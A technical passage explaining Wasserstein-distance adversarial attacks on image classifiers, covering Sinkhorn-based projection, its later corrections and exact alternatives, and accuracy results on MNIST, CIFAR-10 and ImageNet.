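The Wasserstein distance and ℓ∞ rank the two alterations in opposite order. A Wasserstein budget of 1.5 allows the shift and excludes the faint glow on the right, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 does the reverse.

The Wasserstein distance also differs from ℓp norms other than ℓ∞. Suppose an attacker moves the mass of 0.1 in pixel 10 to either pixel 11 or pixel 20. Every ℓp norm gives the two changes the same size, since each time one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains it. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for the first move and 1 for the second, so it addresses Wang and Bovik's complaint that ℓp norms don't account for how pixels are arranged.

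The Wasserstein distance doesn't necessarily match what people see. It multiplies mass by distance moved, so moving a little mass a long way can give the same value as moving a lot of mass a short way. For example, moving the contents of pixel 10 to pixel 20 gives the same distance as shifting the whole block by one pixel, although the first change leaves a stray bright dot and the second is hard to notice.

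### Why projection onto the Wasserstein ball is slow

After a gradient step, PGD holds an image w that usually lies outside the ball around the original image x. The exact projection is the image z that minimises

½ Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)²

subject to W(x, z) ≤ ε. Under ℓ∞ the same task needs one comparison per pixel. Here, simply checking whether z lies within the budget means finding a transport plan, and the search has to settle the plan and the image together.

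Shrinking the whole perturbation gives the nearest image in an ℓ2 ball, but generally not in a Wasserstein ball. It does bring the image back into the Wasserstein ball. As Peyré points out, this version of the Wasserstein distance behaves like a norm for perturbations that add up to zero, so halving the perturbation halves the distance.

The row of 20 pixels shows why. Suppose the gradient step moves 0.02 from pixel 5 to pixel 6 and another 0.02 from pixel 1 to pixel 11. The first move adds 0.02 to the Wasserstein distance and the second adds 0.2, for a total of 0.22. If the budget is 0.11, halving both moves meets it and gives an image at an ℓ2 distance of 0.02 from w. Keeping the short move in full and reducing the long one to 0.009 also meets it, but the ℓ2 distance from w is only 0.016. A good projection therefore reduces long moves more than short ones, which requires identifying the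 long moves.

The transport plan makes this slow to compute. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its plan has 614,656 entries. Cuturi reported in 2013 that the running time of the known exact methods for general costs grew at least as fast as n³ log n for histograms with n entries, and that a single distance between two histograms with a few hundred entries could take more than a few seconds. At three seconds each, the 200,000 projections in a 20-step attack on 10,000 images would take about a week, and a projection is harder to compute than a distance.

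### Entropic regularisation and Sinkhorn scaling

Cuturi's remedy was to change the problem slightly. He added a term that rewards plans for spreading mass over many routes, and minimised

Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

The second sum is the negative of the plan's entropy. It is lowest when every pixel's mass goes to the destinations in the same proportions, regardless of distance. The strength γ, which Cuturi wrote as 1/λ, sets the weight of this term relative to the transport cost.

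The extra term simplifies the solution a great deal. Setting the derivative with respect to each Πᵢⱼ to zero shows that the best plan must have the form

Πᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ / γ)

where u and v are lists of n positive numbers. The cost matrix fixes K in advance, so the n² unknown entries of the plan reduce to 2n unknown multipliers, one for each row and one for each column.

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the row and column multipliers by alternating two corrections. It multiplies each row by the number that gives it the right total, which makes the column totals wrong. It then does the same for each column, which makes the row totals wrong again, but by less than before. Repeating these steps shrinks both errors towards zero.

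In a two-pixel example, the original is x = (0.8, 0.2), the target is z = (0.5, 0.5), and moving a unit of mass from one pixel to the other has a cost of 1. The optimal plan moves 0.3 from the first pixel to the second, so W = 0.3. With γ = 0.5, K has ones on the diagonal and exp(−2), about 0.135, off the diagonal.

| Stage | Stays in pixel 1 | Moves 1 → 2 | Moves 2 → 1 | Stays in pixel 2 | Row totals | Column totals |
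|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (K) | 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 1 | 1.135, 1.135 | 1.135, 1.135 |
| Rows corrected | 0.705 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.176 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.728, 0.272 |
| Columns corrected | 0.484 | 0.176 | 0.016 | 0.324 | 0.659, 0.341 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| After many rounds | 0.494 | 0.306 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The final plan has a transport cost of 0.312, about 4% above the minimum. It moves 0.306 to the second pixel and 0.006 back, an unnecessary exchange that the entropy term encourages. A smaller γ would reduce the excess.

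Each round consists mostly of multiplying K by a list of numbers, which graphics processors do very quickly. In Cuturi's tests on large random histograms, the method ran more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers on the same processor, and was roughly ten times faster again on a graphics card. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, later proved that the running time for a fixed accuracy grows nearly in proportion to the number of entries in the cost matrix, n².

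The speed of Sinkhorn's algorithm depends on γ. Earlier analyses suggested that, when regularisation is weak, the number of rounds needed for an error of order γ grows as 1/γ². In *Effective dynamics of the Sinkhorn algorithm*, Guillaume Wang (2026) describes the algorithm as still the standard method for entropy-regularised transport and proves that the number of rounds grows only as 1/γ. Halving γ should therefore roughly double the number of rounds instead of quadrupling it.

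Users often first run into a more basic problem, numerical underflow. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) explain in *Computational Optimal Transport* that when γ is very small, some entries of K are too close to zero for the computer to store, and the algorithm fails. In single precision, this happens once C/γ exceeds about 100.

Cuturi did not see the approximation as a drawback. On pairs of MNIST digits, his distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones even with weak regularisation, yet they classified digits better than the exact distance did. Approximation error matters more for an attack, because the threat model specifies the exact Wasserstein ball. If the error causes the attack to miss part of that ball, the model under test will look more robust than it is.

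### Deriving the projected Sinkhorn iteration

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds a plan between two known images. In a projection only the original x is known, and the algorithm has to choose the other image so that it is close to w and within budget. Wong and colleagues therefore added the entropy term to the projection problem itself. They minimise

(λ/2) Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

over the image z and the plan Π, subject to

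Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every j, and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε

Dividing the objective by λ gives the ordinary squared distance plus an entropy term with weight γ = 1/λ, so a large λ means weak regularisation. This objective balances entropy against the closeness of z to w, whereas Cuturi's balances it against the transport cost.

The next step replaces the conditions with prices, known as Lagrange multipliers. Let αᵢ be the price attached to the total of row i, βⱼ the price attached to the total of column j, and ψ ≥ 0 the price of exceeding the budget. The combined expression is

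L = (λ/2) Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ − Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ βⱼ (zⱼ − Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ) + ψ (Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε)

For fixed prices, the best plan and image are where the derivatives of L vanish. The derivative with respect to Πᵢⱼ is log Πᵢⱼ + 1 − αᵢ − βⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ, and the derivative with respect to zⱼ is −λ(wⱼ − zⱼ) + βⱼ. Setting both to zero gives

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ)

zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ / λ

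Like Cuturi's, the plan is a fixed table with one multiplier for each row and one for each column. Here ψ replaces the 1/γ in K. In Cuturi's method the user sets 1/γ by hand, whereas this algorithm has to find the value of ψ that makes the plan fit the budget.

Substituting these two formulas into L removes the plan and the image, and leaves a function of the prices alone, the dual:

g(α, β, ψ) = −(1/2λ) Σⱼ βⱼ² − ψε + Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼwⱼ − Σᵢⱼ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ)

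Because the problem is convex, the dual variables that maximise g give the solution to the original problem. For an MNIST digit, there are 784 + 784 + 1 = 1,569 dual variables to optimise, instead of more than 600,000 entries of the transport plan. Wong and colleagues maximise g over one group of dual variables at a time, holding the others fixed.

**The row prices.** The derivative of g with respect to αᵢ vanishes when row i of the plan adds up to xᵢ. Solving for αᵢ gives

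αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ)

This is Sinkhorn's row correction in logarithmic form. The paper's algorithm listing gives the formula correctly, but the version in the main text leaves out log xᵢ and a minus sign.

**The column prices.** Write sⱼ for Σᵢ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1), the total of column j before its own multiplier. The derivative with respect to βⱼ vanishes when

wⱼ − βⱼ / λ = sⱼ exp(βⱼ)

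The left side is the new pixel value zⱼ and the right side is the mass that arrives there, so the update makes the image match the plan. In standard Sinkhorn, the column correction is a simple division, but here the target zⱼ also changes with βⱼ. Ordinary algebra cannot isolate βⱼ because it appears both inside and outside an exponential.

The Lambert W function, which has nothing to do with the Wasserstein distance despite the letter, solves equations of this type. For a positive number y, Lambert(y) is the number r for which r · exp(r) = y. Put r = λwⱼ − βⱼ, which is the same as λzⱼ. The condition becomes r = λsⱼ exp(λwⱼ − r), or r · exp(r) = λsⱼ exp(λwⱼ), so

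βⱼ = λwⱼ − Lambert(λ sⱼ exp(λwⱼ))

The new pixel value is the Lambert term divided by λ. It is always positive, so the projection never returns a negative brightness. However, the problem does not cap pixel values, so a pixel can become brighter than white, which later work had to address.

**The budget price.** No closed formula exists for ψ, so the algorithm takes a step of Newton's method, which estimates the maximum from the slope and the curvature of g. The slope is the plan's current cost minus the budget, and the curvature is minus the sum of ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ². The update is

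ψ ← ψ + t · (Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

with t = 1 unless that would make ψ negative, in which case the algorithm halves t until it doesn't. If the plan is over budget, ψ rises, exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) falls fastest for the longest moves, and the next plan keeps more mass near home. This is how the method cuts long moves harder than short ones.

The algorithm repeats the three updates until the dual variables stop changing, then returns the image w − β/λ. This image has the same total mass as x, even if the gradient step made w brighter or darker overall.

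Suppose the gradient step takes the two-pixel image x = (0.8, 0.2) to w = (0.5, 0.5), and the budget is 0.1. The exact projection moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the second and gives (0.7, 0.3). With λ = 1, the projected Sinkhorn iteration converges to β = (−0.22, 0.22) and ψ ≈ 2.5, and returns (0.72, 0.28). Its plan moves 0.09 to the second pixel and 0.01 back, which uses the whole budget, although the true distance between x and the returned image is only 0.08.

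With λ = 10, the round trip almost vanishes and the answer is correct to four decimal places. Images with hundreds of pixels need a much larger λ, because each pixel holds so little mass that the squared differences are tiny compared with the entropy. Wong and colleagues used 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Once the iteration has converged, the returned image lies inside the true Wasserstein ball, because any plan that satisfies the conditions has at least the minimum transport cost. However, the approximation can leave part of the transport budget unused. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, later found the projection crude enough to make the attack much weaker than it should be.

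### Restricting each pixel to its neighbourhood

The updates still involve sums over all n² pairs of pixels. Wong and colleagues reduced this by allowing mass to move only within the k-by-k square around each pixel. They used k = 5, so mass can move at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically. In colour images, mass stays within its own channel, so red brightness cannot turn into green. Each row of the plan then has at most k² nonzero entries, and the computation per round falls from order n² to order nk².

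| | Pixel values | Full plan, within channels | 5-by-5 local plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 614,656 entries | 19,600 entries |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32 in colour | 3,072 | 3.1 million | 76,800 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 in colour | 150,528 | 7.6 billion | 3.8 million |

The weight for moving mass between two pixels, exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1), depends only on their offset, so the same 25 weights apply everywhere in the image. Each row or column update therefore computes a weighted sum over a 5-by-5 window, as a small blur filter does. In Wu and colleagues' runs with the original values of λ, one projection took 80 to 92 rounds on MNIST and 33 on CIFAR-10. They noted that nobody had established how fast the iteration converges.

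A local plan is still a valid transport plan, so every image the attack reaches lies in the full Wasserstein ball. The restriction only excludes some images in the ball. In the row of 20 pixels, a local plan can shift the block by one pixel but cannot spread mass evenly over the right half, because mass from pixel 10 cannot move past pixel 12.

With small budgets, this probably weakens the attack only slightly. A budget of 0.1 allows 10% of the mass to move by one pixel but only 1% to move by ten pixels, so long moves use up the budget while changing very little of the image. A network that depended on very broad patterns of light and dark would be an exception.

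### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Wong and colleagues ran PGD with this projection against several networks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier classified 94.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. At ε = 0.1, enough to move 10% of an image's mass by one pixel, its accuracy fell to 3%.

They then used the same attack to train a network adversarially, and it kept 76% accuracy at ε = 0.1. They also attacked a network trained for certified robustness to ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy was lower to begin with, at 66%, but fell only to 61% under attack.

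On MNIST the attack needed a larger ε. It succeeded on 50% of the digits at ε = 0.5 and on 94% at ε = 1.

The result for the ℓ∞-certified network is the most surprising, because Gilmer and colleagues had observed that training against one norm did not seem to protect a model under other threat models, and here it apparently did. One plausible reason is that a network trained to ignore small changes to every pixel also becomes less sensitive to brightness moving between neighbouring pixels. Another is that the attack was too weak to find the examples that would have fooled the network. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations, and a stronger attack could lower both the 61% and the 76%. Neither figure is a certificate of robustness for the Wasserstein ball, and such a certificate turned out to be hard to obtain.

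The meaning of the results also depends on the size of these budgets. Shifting a digit on a black background sideways by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1. Moving all the mass by one pixel achieves this distance, and no transport plan can achieve a smaller one, because the centre of mass must also move one pixel. The largest MNIST budget therefore just allows a one-pixel shift, and ε = 0.5 allows only half a pixel. The CIFAR-10 results use a budget of 0.1, which would move such a figure by a tenth of a pixel. Wong and colleagues motivated the distance by its tolerance of shifts and rotations, but this budget allows only very slight ones.

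The same budget allows large changes to pixel values when they form a fine pattern. If every second pixel of a uniform grey image with value 128, in a checkerboard arrangement, passes a fifth of its mass to a neighbour, a tenth of the total mass moves one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Half the pixels drop to about 102 and the other half rise to about 154. The MSE is about 655, more than twice that of the noisy Einstein photograph. A checkerboard that raises and lowers pixels by 8 levels, the largest change that a common ℓ∞ budget allows, has a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.03.

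Broad changes use far more of the budget. On a grey picture 32 pixels wide, shifting mass evenly from the left half to the right half moves it 16 pixels, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of only 1.6 levels per pixel. The ball around this picture therefore includes a checkerboard with changes of 26 levels, but excludes a version with the left half 2 levels darker and the right half 2 levels brighter.

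This makes the fall to 3% less remarkable than "10% of the mass by one pixel" suggests. Ordinary classifiers often fail when every pixel changes by a few levels, and a Wasserstein budget of 0.1 allows much larger changes, as long as the pixels that get lighter are close to those that get darker. The result shows that projected Sinkhorn can find such changes within the transport budget, but not that the altered photographs look unchanged, which a small Wasserstein distance alone cannot guarantee.

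Wong and colleagues observed that the perturbations follow the shapes in the picture, whereas ℓ∞ perturbations often look like noise scattered over the whole image, including the empty background. On MNIST, part of the difference follows from the threat model. A black pixel has no mass to move, and with a 5-by-5 plan it can receive mass only from within two pixels, so the attack can change only the strokes of the digit and a narrow border around them. That explanation doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, because photographs have mass almost everywhere. Wu and colleagues later attributed the pattern to heavy entropic regularisation.

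## Corrections to the Wasserstein attack: brightness, clipping and exact projection

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) corrected the definition of the threat model and strengthened the projected Sinkhorn attack. The same year, Wu and colleagues replaced the attack's approximate projection with an exact one. Both groups then broke the networks that Wong, Schmidt and Kolter had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks.

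### Dimmed digits at a distance of zero

Because Wong and colleagues normalise each image to a total of 1, their distance does not depend on overall brightness. Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of every MNIST test digit by 30, which leaves the distance at 0. The network that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits. Under the written definition, the misclassified digits are adversarial examples with a budget of zero.

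The result counts more against the definition than against the network, because the definition allowed a change that a threat model should exclude. Dividing pixel values by 30 lowers a white stroke on a black background from 255 to about 8, and a person might struggle to read it too.

The original attack never exploited the gap, because it restores each image's total brightness after the projection. Hu and colleagues made equal brightness part of the definition, so an altered image now has to lie within the Wasserstein budget, have the same total brightness as the original, and keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The drawback is that the ball excludes even a slight brightening of the whole picture.

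### Clipping and the constrained projection

The limit on pixel values causes a second problem. The projected Sinkhorn iteration can return a pixel brighter than white, and Wong and colleagues' code clipped such values to 1. Clipping is harmless under an ℓp norm because it only brings a pixel closer to its original value, but under the Wasserstein distance it removes mass. Rescaling the clipped image to a total of 1 then in effect spreads the missing mass over the whole image. If clipping removes 2% of the image's mass from one bright spot, and the rest of the image lies ten pixels away on average, it can add about 0.2 to the distance, twice the budget in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

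The original attack often used less than half its budget, so clipping rarely pushed an image out of the ball. Hu and colleagues' stronger attack reached the boundary. With the old projection followed by clipping, its images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

Their solution builds the limit into the projection. Let r be the value of a white pixel after normalisation, which is 1 divided by the image's total brightness. The new problem is the one Wong and colleagues solved, with the extra condition zⱼ ≤ r for every pixel. Each of these conditions gets its own price, φⱼ ≥ 0, and the formulas for the new image and the new price are

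zⱼ = wⱼ − (βⱼ + φⱼ) / λ

φⱼ = max(0, λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ)

If the dual variable for the brightness limit is positive, substituting the second formula into the first gives zⱼ = r, so the pixel is exactly white. Because its final value is known, the column update no longer needs the Lambert function and becomes the ordinary Sinkhorn correction, βⱼ = log r − log sⱼ, where sⱼ is again the total of column j before its own multiplier is applied. Pixels below the limit keep the old update.

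The extra condition increased the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes on one graphics card. Starting each projection from the dual variables found at the previous PGD step reduced this to 38 minutes. The algorithm stops only when the plan is at most 1% over budget and the total mass is within 0.01 of its correct value.

### Longer steps in a better direction

Hu and colleagues also changed the step that PGD takes before the projection. Wong and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, the usual ℓ∞ step, whereas the new attack uses the ℓ2 step, which follows the gradient itself. It also takes much longer steps, which can change the pixel with the largest gradient by 6% of the image's total mass. An average MNIST pixel holds only about 0.13%.

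The papers state their budgets differently, so comparing their results requires care. Wong and colleagues normalise the whole image at once. Wu and colleagues leave the pixel values alone and multiply ε by the total brightness, which has the same effect. Hu and colleagues normalise the red, green and blue channels separately, add the three distances, and report ε multiplied by the number of pixels. Under their definition, moving 10% of the brightness in each channel by one pixel counts as 0.3 instead of 0.1, and appears in their CIFAR-10 results as 307. Their ε is three times that of the other two papers for a photograph with equal brightness in all three channels, but greyscale digits need no such conversion.

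The next table converts their figures back to ε by dividing them by the number of pixels, 784 for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. It gives the accuracy of the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained adversarially.

| Attack | MNIST, ε ≈ 0.13 | MNIST, ε ≈ 0.26 | CIFAR-10, ε ≈ 0.10 | CIFAR-10, ε ≈ 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 91% | 82% | 81% |
| With longer steps | 88% | 69% | 55% | 23% |
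| With longer steps along the gradient | 39% | 8% | 20% | 9% |

The CIFAR-10 network classifies about 82% of unaltered photographs correctly, so the original attack had barely reduced its accuracy at ε ≈ 0.10. The new attack reduces accuracy to 20% at the same ε, which is only about 0.03 on Wong and colleagues' scale. Both changes to the step contribute, and neither allows the attacker any additional perturbations, so the earlier robustness figures were largely due to the weakness of the original attack.

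Training on the stronger attack helped. Hu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network kept 52% accuracy at ε ≈ 0.10. But the network's accuracy stays between 42% and 44% as the budget rises from about 0.2 to 1.6. An eightfold increase should uncover more errors, so the plateau suggests that the attack had stalled, which makes the 52% figure harder to trust.

### Why the old projection pulled images inward

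An exact projection leaves a point alone if it already lies inside the ball and moves any other point to the boundary. To test whether projected Sinkhorn does this, Wu and colleagues generated two random images of 20 by 20 pixels that were 0.797 apart, and projected one onto balls of two sizes centred on the other.

| Radius of the ball | Correct distance after projection | Distance after projected Sinkhorn |
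|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.267 to 0.437 |
| 1.0 | 0.797 | 0.356 to 0.555 |

The ranges come from different strengths of entropic regularisation, with weaker regularisation giving larger distances. The image in the second row was already within budget, but the algorithm still moved it a long way towards the centre. Weakening the regularisation further was not a workable fix, because the number of rounds rose from 21 to 197 in the second row and the computation failed at γ = 0.00005.

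The two-pixel image x = (0.8, 0.2) shows the mechanism. With λ = 10, projected Sinkhorn gave an almost perfect answer for the distant point (0.5, 0.5). If the gradient step instead leads to w = (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.1 away, and the budget is 0.2, the correct answer is w itself. With the same λ, the algorithm returns about (0.836, 0.164), only 0.036 from the original. Its plan sends 0.118 from the second pixel to the first and 0.082 back. The entropy term favours this exchange, which uses up the whole budget although most of the movement cancels out.

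The two cases differ because of the other term in the objective, the squared distance between w and z. This term is large when w is far outside the ball, which limits the effect of the entropy term, but it is tiny when w is close to x, so the entropy term determines the solution. The imbalance is worse in larger images because the entropy term grows with the logarithm of the number of pixels.

This is especially harmful in PGD, which relies on many small steps. Each small step ends near the centre, and the projection then undoes much of that step. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PGD with projected Sinkhorn barely lowered a network's accuracy when the steps were small, and worked only with steps so long that its progress became erratic. This effect probably explains part of the improvement Hu and colleagues got from longer steps.

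The original attack missed much of the ball. In a check on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, an exact solver found that the altered digits were at an average distance of only 0.110 from the originals.

### Searching over transport plans

The remedy begins with a change of variable. Instead of searching for an altered image and then looking for a plan that reaches it, Wu and colleagues search over the plans directly. A plan Π determines its image, since the new value of pixel j is the total of column j. The attack becomes

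maximise L(column totals of Π, y)

subject to Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ δ

where L is the model's loss, y is the correct label and δ is ε times the total brightness. The condition on the columns has disappeared, because the columns can now add up to anything. The gradient is simple too. Moving a little mass to pixel j has the same effect on the classifier wherever the mass came from, so every row of the gradient is the same list, the ordinary gradient with respect to the image.

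PGD now takes a step from the current plan to a table G, which usually breaks the rules, and needs the nearest valid plan to G. Only one condition ties the rows together, the limit on total cost. Give that limit a price ψ, as in the Sinkhorn version. For a fixed ψ, the problem splits into separate rows:

1. Subtract ψCᵢⱼ from each entry of G, which penalises long moves.
2. In each row, subtract one further number from every entry and replace negative results with zero. Choose the number so that the row adds up to xᵢ.

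The second step is a standard operation that consists of a sort and a few sums. The algorithm then computes the transport cost of the resulting plan. If this exceeds the limit, ψ has to rise, and otherwise it can fall. Bisection finds the right value by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range.

Take x = (0.8, 0.2) again, with a budget of 0.1, and start from the plan that leaves everything in place. Suppose the gradient step adds 0.3 to each entry that leads to the second pixel. The rows of G are then (0.8, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). A formula in the paper bounds ψ between 0 and 2.4.

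| ψ tested | Mass moved | Next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | Lower ψ |
| 0.6 | 0 | Lower ψ |
| 0.3 | 0 | Lower ψ |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | Lower ψ |
| 0.075 | 0.1125 | Raise ψ |
| 0.1125 | 0.0938 | Lower ψ |

The search converges to ψ = 0.1, where the plan moves exactly 0.1 and the image is (0.7, 0.3). There is no entropy term, and no mass moves back and forth. In the real attacks, 15 tests were usually enough, fewer than half the rounds that projected Sinkhorn needed. Each round was also five to seven times faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10, partly because projected Sinkhorn spent about a quarter of its running time evaluating the Lambert function.

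The projection is exact in the sense that it finds the nearest plan, which does not necessarily give the nearest image. The search still covers every image in the ball, because each has at least one valid plan. When Wu and colleagues used the method to solve their two test problems on random images, it returned the correct distances, 0.500 and 0.797.

### The Frank–Wolfe variant

The second attack avoids projection altogether. The Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956, first asks which valid plan would raise the loss most if the loss were a straight-line function of the plan. It then mixes that plan with the current one:

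Π ← (1 − η) · Π + η · Π̂

where Π̂ is the plan it has found and η is 2/(t + 1) at step t. A mixture of two valid plans is always valid, so nothing has to be brought back into the ball, and the attacker has no step size to tune.

Finding Π̂ is again a matter of choosing ψ. Mass from pixel i should go wherever the gain in loss minus ψ times the distance is greatest. The trouble is that the correct price often makes two destinations equally good. If all the mass sits in one pixel and the budget allows half of it to move, then at the correct price moving and staying are worth the same, and a rounding error could send everything, twice what the budget allows. Wu and colleagues therefore bring back a small entropy term, which splits the mass smoothly:

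Π̂ᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp((gⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp((gₖ − ψCᵢₖ)/γ)

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the loss at pixel j, scaled so that the largest is 1. With γ = 0.001, nearly all the mass goes to the best destination unless two are almost tied. Each round takes between a third and half as long as the exact projection, but the attack is slightly weaker.

Neither attack stops pixels from exceeding white while it runs. Wu and colleagues add a correction that finds a nearby plan in which no column total exceeds 1. The correction is slow, so they apply it only once, at the end, whereas Hu and colleagues enforce the limit at every step. It also weakens the attack, sometimes a lot. On an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the correction raised accuracy under the exact attack from 42.6% to 63.4%.

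### Accuracy under the exact attacks

These tests used the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had attacked. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wu and colleagues used a standard network that labelled 72 of their 100 test images correctly. They describe the adversarial images they made from this set as the first Wasserstein adversarial examples on ImageNet. The table shows results for projected Sinkhorn with the weakest regularisation that ran without numerical failure.

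| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 | ImageNet, ε = 0.001 | ImageNet, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, projected Sinkhorn | 89.9% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 38.1% |
| PGD, exact projection | 30.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 33.5% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

With the original regularisation and ε = 0.005, projected Sinkhorn left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 85.7%. Wong and colleagues needed ε = 0.1 to reduce the same network's accuracy to 3%, so the exact attack does about as well with an ε one-twentieth as large. The old method also had an advantage in this comparison, because Wu and colleagues did not correct its images for pixels brighter than white.

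The ImageNet test used only 100 photographs, but the gap of more than 30 percentage points at ε = 0.005 is too large to be due to chance. Before the final correction, the exact attack succeeded on every image. After it, the attack failed on seven. This may be more because the correction is crude than because the network is robust, since the correction doesn't take the classifier's loss into account.

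The exact attack was even more damaging to the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained adversarially. At ε = 0.1, their MNIST network kept 95.0% accuracy against the attack used to train it, but 1.1% against the exact attack. An ordinary MNIST network kept 63.4% against the exact attack, so the training seems to have made the network more fragile. The training did help on CIFAR-10, where the trained network kept 42.2% at ε = 0.005 and the ordinary one kept 3.4%.

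These figures also allow a rough comparison of the two 2020 attacks. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 1.1% with a budget of 0.1. Hu and colleagues' attack on the same trained network left accuracy at 68% with a smaller budget and 39% with a larger one. The test images may have differed, because Hu and colleagues' MNIST figures start at 100% although the network's ordinary accuracy is 97%, but that could hardly explain the gap.

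The faster attack makes better training practical. Wu and colleagues trained new networks with Frank–Wolfe and compared networks by their lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks.

| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with projected Sinkhorn | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Trained with Frank–Wolfe | 59.7% | 56.8% |

The Frank–Wolfe MNIST network was trained at ε = 0.3, because training collapsed at 0.4 and 0.5. Its accuracy on unaltered digits is 95.8%, slightly below the older network's 97.3%. The Frank–Wolfe CIFAR-10 network is slightly more accurate on unaltered photographs than the older one.

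In the MNIST tests, the older trained network's accuracy under Frank–Wolfe rose from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5. A network cannot be safer against a larger budget, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so this result is a reason not to rely on any single attack. Without the final correction, accuracy fell steadily as ε grew, and Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to a poor fit between the correction and the attack.

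### Where the shapes came from

Wong and colleagues' perturbations show the outlines of objects, which had made the Wasserstein distance look well suited to pictures. Wu and colleagues attribute the outlines to heavy regularisation, which makes every pixel share its mass with its neighbours, whatever the classifier's gradient. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 100, 100, 100, 20, 20, 20, and each passes 5% of its mass to each neighbour. Inside the bright and dark parts, the exchanges cancel. At the edge, the bright pixel passes 5 to the dark pixel and receives 1, so the row becomes 100, 100, 96, 24, 20, 20. The perturbation is zero except at the edge, so over a whole photograph it looks like a line drawing of the objects.

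In the same example, the exchanges move about 8% of the row's mass by one pixel, but the Wasserstein distance between the old and new rows is only about 0.01, so most of that movement is unnecessary.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues varied γ in the Frank–Wolfe attack. At γ = 0.001, the attack moved only a few pixels and produced no visible outlines. Outlines appeared as γ rose, and at γ = 10 they resembled those from projected Sinkhorn. Since the threat model was the same throughout, this is strong evidence that the outlines came from the algorithm.

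The near-exact attacks remove one reason for thinking the Wasserstein distance perceptually natural, because they show what the distance itself permits. It depends little on whether a change is spread out or concentrated. Take a CIFAR-10-sized image in which every value is 100, and a budget of 0.005. An attacker can lower half the values by one level and raise their neighbours by one, which gives an MSE of 1 and which people are unlikely to notice. With the same budget, the attacker can instead move the full contents of about 15 values into their neighbours, leaving about 15 values at 0 and 15 at 200. The MSE is then about 100, and the image has visible specks. A method that searches the Wasserstein ball properly can produce these specks, and the sparse perturbations suggest that it often does something similar.

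That doesn't prove that people notice them, since neither group tested viewers and a few altered pixels in a busy photograph may go unseen. The other argument for the measure, that small shifts and rotations produce small distances, also still holds, because it depends on the distance itself, not on any attack.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

If the Wasserstein ball captures natural changes, a network trained to resist attacks inside it should be more robust to those changes. Hu and colleagues tested this by shifting, rotating and blurring the test images by fixed amounts. The table gives some of their results for an ordinary network and their Wasserstein-trained one.

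| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
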